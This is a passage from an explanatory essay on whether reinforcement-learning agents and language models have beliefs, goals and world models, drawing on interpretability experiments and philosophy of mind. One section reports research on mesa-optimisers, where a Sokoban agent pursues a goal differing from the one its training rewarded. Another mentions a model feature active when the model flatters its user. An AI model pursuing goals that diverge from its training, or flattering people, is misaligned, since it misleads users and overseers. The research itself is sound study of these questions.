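Taufeeque and colleagues also used their account to improve the agent. They reasoned that stronger extension kernels would help the network keep long routes active, so they multiplied the kernel weights by 1.4. The agent, trained only on 10 by 10 boards, then solved a 40 by 40 level. This is good evidence for the account, because an edit based on a wrong theory would be unlikely to help.

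The extension kernels encode where a box will be after a push, and the negative activations rule out pushes into walls. The network's weights therefore contain part of a model of the game, although training rewarded the network only for playing well. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of a sufficiently general agent must determine such a model.

The account is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a pattern in 21 of the 96 channels, and their labels simplify the others. They tried to predict the activations of the box-movement channels from the visible objects and the moves that followed, and their predictions had a correlation of about 0.66 with the real activations. They studied one network in detail, but found the same kinds of kernel in four others they had trained from different random seeds.

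### Whether the Sokoban agent pursues a goal of its own

AI safety researchers call a trained system a "mesa-optimiser" if it searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the one its training rewarded. Taufeeque and colleagues present the Sokoban network as proof that mesa-optimisers exist. They also found a small difference between what the network pursues and what its training rewarded. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1 in training, so shorter solutions received more reward, but the activations in the path channels do not depend on a route's length. The network usually chooses short routes because all routes grow at a limited speed and the short ones connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

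An observer who used inverse reinforcement learning on this agent would probably infer that it dislikes taking extra steps. That inference would predict the agent's choices well in ordinary levels, but would fail in a level where the longer route connected first.

Whether the network counts as an optimiser depends on how strictly we define the term. It builds routes, discards the blocked ones and selects one of the rest, which fits Bush and colleagues' definition of planning reasonably well. But it selects the route with the strongest activation, without calculating how much reward each would bring.

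It is also unclear whether getting the boxes onto the targets is a goal for the network. When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, their network still built routes from boxes to targets, even with nothing there to push the boxes. On some of these boards, the routes later disappeared. The network therefore seems to connect boxes to targets automatically on any board. To test for a goal in the psychologists' sense, an experimenter would have to make one kind of target worthless and then check whether the network still built routes from it.

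### Foraging with a limited view

A Sokoban agent observes the whole board, but most animals have to remember places they can no longer see. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built a simulated world called ForageWorld, in which an agent observes only a 9 by 11 window of a 96 by 96 arena. It has to find cows to eat and water to drink, sleep when tired, and avoid predators. Its reward at each step is

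R = 0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

An agent earns 0.5 when all four levels are above 5, and 0.2 less for each one that is below 5. It gets no reward for exploring or returning to a place.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues studied the trained agents much as biologists study animals. In a new arena, an agent first explored in widening loops around its starting point and later returned directly to places where it had found food. Networks without memory did much worse. To find out what influenced where agents returned, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the return visits, assuming that an agent chose its destination 50 steps before eating there. Agents preferred places they had visited recently and places where they had seen more cows, eaten less often and met fewer predators. They showed no preference for places near water.

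A learned response to remembered features could produce these choices, even though they look like a sensible weighing of food against danger. It could also produce the maze network's choices between cheese and corner. ForageWorld would allow a better test, because the agent's hunger is one of its inputs. An experimenter could set the food reading to full, as psychologists let a rat eat before a devaluation test, and see whether the agent still went to the cows.

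The researchers also looked for signs of planning in the network's memory. Linear decoders predicted the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. They describe this as evidence of long memory and planning, and say that such abilities can emerge without any explicit model of the world. However, they had also trained these agents to report their position at every step, and without this training, decoding fell to chance. The agents' sense of position therefore came from an objective that the designers had added. It seemed to be useful, since agents without it did worse in large arenas.

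The evidence for planning is weaker still. An agent's current position predicts its position 50 steps later well, particularly if the agent spends about a quarter of its time asleep, as these agents did. The decoders could not predict positions relative to the agent, as one would expect if the network encoded where the agent was but not where it was going. Activation interventions like those on the Sokoban agents could help show whether these agents plan.

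*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) found signs of a learned world model in an agent trained on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The critic's estimates of future reward reflected the conditions for collecting a diamond and the effects of food and water on health, although nobody had trained the agent to predict these things. The agent's policy may have learned something different from its critic, as happened in CoinRun.

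### A language model judged by its moves

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studied GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight language model. The model can produce sentences about its goals, but the researchers relied on its moves and activations. They gave it a grid written in symbols and told it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. It chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from completely open to mazes with a single path between any two squares.

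The model chose fewer optimal moves in larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This rules out a simple preference for one direction, such as the maze network's tendency to go up and to the right.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. The 75% figure is less striking given that fewer than 3% of moves were non-optimal and about half of all random moves would bring an agent closer to any given square. In a third kind of grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67% of runs, and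 it reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% in the same grids without a key.

The paper suggests that the model has learned from text to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt also explained the symbols for keys and doors, which may have made the key seem relevant. In Langosco and colleagues' game of keys and chests, by contrast, the agent had learned to collect keys because using them earned it rewards.

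### Comparing the moves with a decoded map

To find out how many of the non-optimal moves were due to errors in the model's representation of where things were, the researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The probe received activations from the end of the prompt and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

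The best probe identified about 70% to 75% of squares correctly. A linear probe identified only 39%, so the activations contain the information, but much of it is not in a form that a linear probe can read. The decoded maps often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but even in the largest grids, the most likely goal position was on average less than two squares from the true one. The maps were less reliable for walls. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60%, perhaps because the activations then had more to do with the next move than with the grid.

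The researchers then worked out the best moves on both the real grid and the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were not optimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. The figure was 88% in grids with few walls and 37% in the densest mazes. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures are due to an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

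This conclusion needs some caution, because the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map at every grid size. In 7 by 7 grids, for example, 97.3% of moves were optimal on the real grid and 90.1% on the decoded one. Moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the real grid (61% to 87% of the time, depending on grid size). The model must therefore have used information that the probe missed, and some of its apparent false beliefs may be probe errors. In open grids, two of the four possible moves are also often optimal, so even an arbitrary wrong map would make some mistakes look sensible.

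To allow for the blur, the researchers also considered up to ten likely positions for the agent and the goal. More of the model's moves then counted as optimal than when judged on the real grid. But each extra position makes it easier for a move to count as optimal, so this result adds little support.

The activations also contained some information about future moves. A decoder that had to predict ten moves at once got the first one right 66% of the time from activations recorded after the reasoning and 42% of the time from those recorded before it, compared with 25% for guessing. It got all of the first five moves right in only 7% of cases, far more often than guessing would (0.1%) but much less often than if the activations had contained a complete plan.

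### Interventions that did nothing

If the decoded map guides the model's moves, changing the map should change the moves. The researchers took pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and shared no optimal move. They copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other, at one of three layers. The chosen move never changed in 456 attempts, whether they copied activations where the probes had read the map or at the symbols for the grid itself.

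Copying the activations at every layer did change the move. When the two grids had the same best move, the model's move stayed the same in all 144 attempts, so copying alone did not disrupt its choice. But replacing every layer's activations for the grid symbols is almost the same as giving the model the other grid, so it reveals little about how the model stores the position of the goal. The paper's explanation is that the information is spread over many layers. Later layers in a language model can also use the unchanged parts of the text again, which may cancel the effect of changing a single layer.

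In the Sokoban agent, the vectors that best decoded the plan could also be used to change it. There is no such evidence for the map decoded from GPT-OSS-20B. Many of the model's mistakes agree with the map (the 57.9% figure), but this does not show that the map caused them.

### When the better move is readable but not chosen

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports another kind of failure in the same model, GPT-OSS-20B. The study tested it and two other language models in a 5 by 5 grid where the agent could observe only the four neighbouring squares but kept a record of what it had seen. GPT-OSS-20B reached the goal within 24 steps on 55% of maps. In about a third of its runs, it kept alternating between the same two actions.

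Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the value of each possible move from the model's activations. They defined a move's value by how far from the goal it would leave the agent, based on the parts of the map the agent had seen. They then compared the probe's highest-ranked move with the move the model made.

| | Probe ranks the best move first | Probe does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model makes the best move | 62.2% | 0.1% |
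| Model makes a worse move | 37.5% | 0.2% |

The model made nearly all of its mistakes when its activations contained enough information to identify the best move. It may have failed to use that information. A false belief about the grid would not explain these mistakes, and a different goal would explain them only if it favoured the worse moves.

The probe, rather than the model, may have worked out which move was best. The explored part of the map was also easy to decode, and finding the best move on such a small board takes little extra calculation. Luo and colleagues reply that the probe was still right when the agent had to go round a known obstacle, where simply moving closer to the goal would fail. This makes it less likely that the probe relied on a crude shortcut, but it does not show that the model itself compares the moves.

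When Luo and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction that the probe used to read value, the effects on the model's choices were small and inconsistent. They then recorded how the activations changed when they marked a square as blocked instead of free, and learned which changes went with changes in the value of a move. Pushing in those directions influenced the model's choices more consistently, especially in the later layers. When they used the probe to decide when to intervene and pushed in the new directions, the agents did better both in the grid and in a simulated online shop.

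## What internal evidence can and cannot decide

Experiments on an agent's activations can help show what it believes or wants only if its beliefs and goals depend on what happens inside it. Philosophers disagree about whether they do, and often discuss the question using an imaginary machine that behaves just like a thinking person but only looks up its responses.

### A machine that looks everything up

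In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one party's replies all make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types the next sentence. After the person replies, it searches again using everything typed so far. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking.

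Nobody could build this machine, because by one rough estimate that Block discusses, it would need to store about 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But Block was arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

The machine does not have to use language. If a creature's senses have limited resolution, it can receive only finitely many sequences of inputs in a lifetime, so programmers could in principle store a movement for each. A table for the maze network would be simpler, because the network responds only to the current image. An image consists of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, each between 0 and 255, so there are 256^12,288 possible images, a number with almost 30,000 digits. A table that stored the network's output for each image would move the mouse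 just as the network does, including past the cheese.

Block allowed that a system could think without working as people do. He would call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information very differently. He excluded only certain kinds of process, so his view is compatible with Rajcic and Søgaard's point that systems with different mechanisms can pursue the same goal.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that nobody has to think of the replies in advance. If a program could model a human mind, automatic rewriting rules could turn it into a table with the same responses. McDermott argues that anyone who attributes mental states to the original program should also attribute them to the table. The maze table has this kind of origin, since nobody chose its moves.

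This weakens Block's claim that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers, but a table may still only repeat the results of thinking done elsewhere. Block compares such a table to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until we learn that he copies each one's moves against the other. The maze table similarly repeats the results of processing done when the network ran.

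The table and the network would also respond differently to internal changes. Altering one entry in the table changes the mouse's behaviour for one image, whereas editing the channels that track the cheese can redirect the mouse in many mazes.

### Theories of belief and internal structure

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) ranks theories of belief and desire by how much they require of an agent's internal structure. Applying these requirements to the maze network and its table shows which theories could treat the two differently.

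| Theory | What beliefs and desires require | Could the network have them if the table does not? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that an interpreter can explain as rational | No |
| Dispositionalism about behaviour | Tendencies to act in ways that would satisfy the agent's desires if its beliefs were true | No |
| Dispositionalism that includes thinking | Also tendencies for some mental states to lead to others | Yes |
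| Dispositionalism that includes experience | Also tendencies to have conscious experiences | Yes |
| Representationalism | Internal states with contents and causal powers, which work roughly as common sense says beliefs and desires do | Yes |
| Psychofunctionalism | Internal states with the roles that psychology finds in human thought | Yes |

The first two theories make it fairly easy for simple agents to have beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that, on some dispositionalist views, even a simple reinforcement learning agent has beliefs if it responds to changes in its environment in ways that promote its goals. The maze network might qualify because it adjusts its route to new walls, and if it does qualify, its table would too.

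Some interpretationists also require that attributing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as a mechanism does. This requirement would not clearly exclude the lookup table, because knowing that the mouse's moves are looked up doesn't let us predict which way it will turn unless we also look up the entry.

Representationalists need to know more about the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the representationalist conditions are easily met by "language agents", which combine a language model with files that record the agent's observations and aims in English. The sentences in these files can be true or false, and they affect what the agent does. A policy without language has no such files, so a researcher has to find internal states that play the same role. The maze network's cheese-tracking channels are at least candidates, because they influence moves in many different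 mazes. The table has a separate entry for each image and no state that represents the cheese's position across mazes.

If belief requires conscious experience, none of the experiments on policies can establish that an agent has beliefs. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whose account of belief includes experience, would treat an agent with the right behaviour and thinking but no experience as a borderline believer. Under psychofunctionalism, the maze network might not count as having beliefs, because it works so differently from a human mind.

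Internal evidence is useful even to someone who thinks that only behaviour matters. On that view, an agent's beliefs and goals depend on how it would behave in a wide range of situations, too many for anyone to test. If a researcher knows that a maze-solving network finds cheese through a few channels, she can predict its moves in untested mazes. She would have reason not to generalise from the tested mazes if she discovered that the system was a lookup table, unless she also knew how its entries were chosen.

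### Solving for beliefs and desires

In the 1970s, Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how an interpreter could work out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch, a task they called radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter had only facts about behaviour. Lewis's interpreter knew every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what was happening inside him, and had to "solve for the rest".

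Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a computational version of Lewis's project. The interpreter works out a network's attitudes from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its environment. Lewis knew that nobody had enough information about a real person's brain to do this, but engineers already have nearly all the computational facts about an artificial network.

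Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, one entry might record the goal of winning, and the next 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win. For the maze network, the entry "cheese, bottom left" would not be enough, because it leaves out the attitude.

No log of a system's attitudes could be complete, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests recording only the most important attitudes or those active at the time. He expects a neural network's active judgements to be in its activations and its standing beliefs to be in its weights.

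This approach suits agents without language because the contents do not have to resemble sentences. Chalmers includes maps and other representations that can be accurate or inaccurate. He also uses "attitude" broadly enough that having one does not require a mind, so even a thermostat has a goal. An engineer can therefore study a policy's goals without first deciding whether it has mental states, but finding such a goal does not show that the policy has a mind.

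Knowing all the computational facts about a system is not enough to attribute attitudes to it without a theory of how those facts determine attitudes. According to Chalmers, on most theories a state's content depends on the information it carries, how the system uses it, or both. On many theories, content also depends on the environment. Suppose an exact copy of the maze network steers a warehouse robot, and the robot's camera image of a yellow parcel matches the image of the cheese in training. The copy's activations could be identical to the original's, yet on these theories they might represent parcels. Chalmers replies that an interpreter can include facts about the environment, or look only for "narrow" content, which depends on internal states alone.

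Goals are a harder problem for current methods. To train a probe for the cheese's position, a researcher needs many mazes labelled with that position, which the simulator provides. Training a probe for whether the network wants the cheese would require mazes labelled by whether it did, and nobody has those labels.

### Conditions on representation

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* connects several philosophical conditions on representation with experiments on neural networks. The table combines some of these conditions with the requirement that a representation can be wrong.

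| Condition on a state | Relevant experiment | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It carries information about something | Train a probe and test it on new inputs | Whether the agent uses the information |
| The agent uses it | Change the state and see whether behaviour changes as predicted | Which of several possible contents it has |
| It can be wrong | Find cases where it conflicts with the facts and see whether behaviour follows it | Whether it has a broader content that makes it accurate |
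| It fits a wider structure | Compare relations between states with relations between things in the world | Which set of things with that structure it represents |
| Training selected it for its role | Study how it developed, or train again with different rewards | Which of the features that coincided in training matters |

An experiment on GPT-3, a language model that processed only text, illustrates the fourth condition. The experimenters showed it grids of numbers and a few examples of which positions counted as north or east. It could then apply "south" and "west" correctly, which suggests that it had learned how the directions relate to each other. It could also learn a version in which all the directions were rotated. The relations were the same in both versions, so they alone could not determine which direction "north" referred to.

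A state may also affect behaviour without fitting into a wider structure. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed more than one sentence, but less than one would expect from a change of belief.

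Studying training can show whether a network works like a lookup table. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also discusses an experiment in which a network learned modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. At first the network memorised the sums it had been given and did badly on others. Later it learned to place numbers on a circle and add them there, and then lost the parts that had stored individual answers. Its success on new sums was already evidence of a general method, and examining its internal states showed what the method was.

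### Reading a state and changing it

A successful probe may itself perform some of the computation that a researcher attributes to the network. Suppose Othello-GPT stored only the list of moves so far. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello from its own training and compute the board from that list. Restricting the probe to a simple calculation makes this less likely, but even a simple probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads.

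The conclusions a probe can support also depend on which examples the researcher thinks to include. For an agent from the colour experiments that finds its target through the green channel, a researcher might train a probe for "yellow" on images that contain either a yellow object or nothing. The probe could be right every time, and editing the activations it reads could change where the agent goes. Both results would suggest that the agent represents yellow, although it cannot distinguish yellow from green or white. Adding green and white objects to the test would reveal the mistake.

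Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to re-express activations as combinations of a few patterns from a very large set. Researchers don't have to choose labels in advance, but someone still has to name the patterns afterwards. One well-known pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, but Chalmers notes that other bridges can also activate it. Another is active when the model flatters its user. Chalmers points out that a system can flatter people without having a concept of flattery, so this pattern may reflect how the model is behaving rather than what it represents.

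Interventions show that a network uses a state, but the same change in behaviour can fit different contents. Suppose a network's preference for left over right is (2*p* − 1)*u*, as it was for the animal with belief *p* about where the food was and desire *u* for it. A researcher reverses an internal state, and the network turns the other way. If the state was the belief, the edit replaced *p* with 1 − *p*. If it was the desire, the edit replaced *u* with −*u*. The results are identical:

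(2(1 − p) − 1)u = (2p − 1)(−u) = −(2p − 1)u

More options would help show whether an edit changed the network's belief or its goal. Suppose there are five branches, with food in the first, and the researcher tries to make the network believe that the food is in the fourth. If the edit works and the network wants food, it should go to the fourth branch. If the edit has instead made the network want to avoid food, it should avoid the first branch but have no reason to prefer the fourth to the other three.

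Editing the maze network's cheese-tracking channels sent the mouse to particular places, which suggests that the channels carry a location and not just a value. Finding out whether they mean "the cheese is here" or "go here" would require a network that uses the cheese's location in at least two ways, for example by approaching the cheese after one signal and avoiding it after another.

### Labelling the parts

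In *Learning human preferences*, Stuart Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of access to an agent. With black-box access, an observer can find out what the agent would do given any input. White-box access also reveals the algorithm that produces this behaviour. With structured white-box access, the observer also knows what the parts of the algorithm mean, for instance that one part holds beliefs and another holds preferences.

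Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour, as the maze network and its table do. White-box access shows which one is running and so rules out some interpretations, such as the idea that the Sokoban agent takes short routes because it dislikes extra steps.

There are also many ways to label the parts of one algorithm. Suppose information flows from the senses into two components, and from both of them into a third that selects actions. One could call either of the first two components "beliefs" and the other "preferences" without changing how information flows. One could even count almost the whole agent as the action selector and treat the other two components as wires that pass information along. This corresponds to a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which ignores its reward and always produces the same policy.

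Armstrong thinks that a preference for simplicity works well for choosing between algorithms but badly for choosing between ways of labelling their parts. The labelling with the oversized action selector is simpler than a sensible one, because nobody has to specify where the beliefs and preferences begin and end. He therefore argues that an observer must add assumptions about what beliefs and preferences are like, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs as new observations arrive.

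That assumption would be of limited use with the maze network. Its activations change with every image and its weights are fixed after training, so an observer might look for momentary beliefs in the activations and preferences in the weights. But any general knowledge of how mazes work must also be in the weights, so the speed of change cannot separate that knowledge from preferences.

An agent may also have no component that corresponds to preferences. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that preferences might be something an observer calculates from many parts of an agent but the agent itself never does. Another argued that separating out preferences can still make an agent easier to describe. When two hockey teams switch sides between periods, an observer who knows that each team wants to score doesn't need a new account of how everyone plays. If an attribution helps in this way,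 an interpretationist can accept it without finding a matching component. A representationalist would still want to know which internal states carry the preference.

### When a network contains a world model

"World model" is another label that researchers apply to parts of a network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a definition that others can test. Let α(w) be the input the network receives when the world is in state *w*, and let f₁ turn that input into activations. The activations contain a model of some aspect φ of the world if there is a simple function *g* such that

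φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

For the maze network, φ(w) might be the cheese's position, and *g* might be a linear probe. The researcher chooses φ, and for realistic situations Li and colleagues suggest limiting the choice to things people can understand, though they admit that this limit is vague. A network could also have a model of something for which people have no concept, and researchers who follow this limit would be unlikely to look for it.

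Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could extract the same information directly from the input. Suppose a maze is black except for one pixel of cheese with brightness 1. Multiplying each pixel's brightness by its column number and adding the results gives the cheese's column, so a network that passes on this information has not learned a model of it. But the number of steps to the cheese depends on the walls, and no simple sum of pixel values gives it in every maze.

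A model is "emergent" if no simple function can read it from the output. It is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output, which researchers can test by changing the model and checking whether the output changes.

The lookup table shows why the function *g* needs further limits. Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it just looks up sequences of moves. But suppose someone builds the maze table as a network with one unit per image, and only the unit for the current image is active. A linear probe could give each unit a weight equal to the number of steps to the cheese in that image. The probe would be right for every image in the table, but only because it had stored the answers itself. Testing it on images left out of its training would expose this, since it would not have learned weights for their units. Li and colleagues also suggest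 checking whether a similar probe works when a random function replaces the network's processing.

### Predicting what actions will do

The definition that Li and colleagues give covers only the current state of the world, but an agent that plans also has to predict the results of its actions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. Different states of the world must have different internal representations, and predictions must agree with what happens:

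f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

Here *r*(*s*) is the network's representation of state *s*, *f* is the real effect of action *a*, and *f̂* is the effect the network predicts. Predicting from the representation should give the same result as taking the action and then representing the new state.

To test this, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave each network the start of a recorded run and the actions that followed. The network predicted its own later representations without seeing the rest of the run, and they compared these predictions with the representations it formed when it did see the rest. One task was again to swing a pole up and balance it on a cart. The table compares two systems that started with a single image and the true velocities of the cart and pole. The velocity error is a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled answers.

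| System | Agreement after 10 steps | Agreement after 30 steps | Velocity error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 79.5% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 865 |
| LeWM | 99.3% | 94.4% | 1.3% | 195 |

A probe could read the velocities accurately from both systems. TD-MPC2 earned far more reward than LeWM, although its predictions were almost useless after 30 steps. It had learned from rewards, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that its policy and its estimates of future reward may have compensated for the poor predictions. LeWM learned only to predict and then used its predictions to plan. Its predictions were much better, but swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps.

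In a separate demonstration, a planner used an exact simulator of the task with random errors added to its predictions. Probes could still read the current state perfectly while the planner's rewards fell. A probe can therefore show that an agent represents its current state correctly without revealing that the agent mispredicts the effects of its actions.

These results do not contradict the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which applies to agents that succeed at many complex goals. Each of these systems had one task, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested only three simple environments. TD-MPC2's policy may also contain more accurate information about the cart and pole than the component designed to predict their motion. If so, a researcher who treated that component's predictions as the agent's expectations could be wrong, even though the agent's designers labelled the component themselves.
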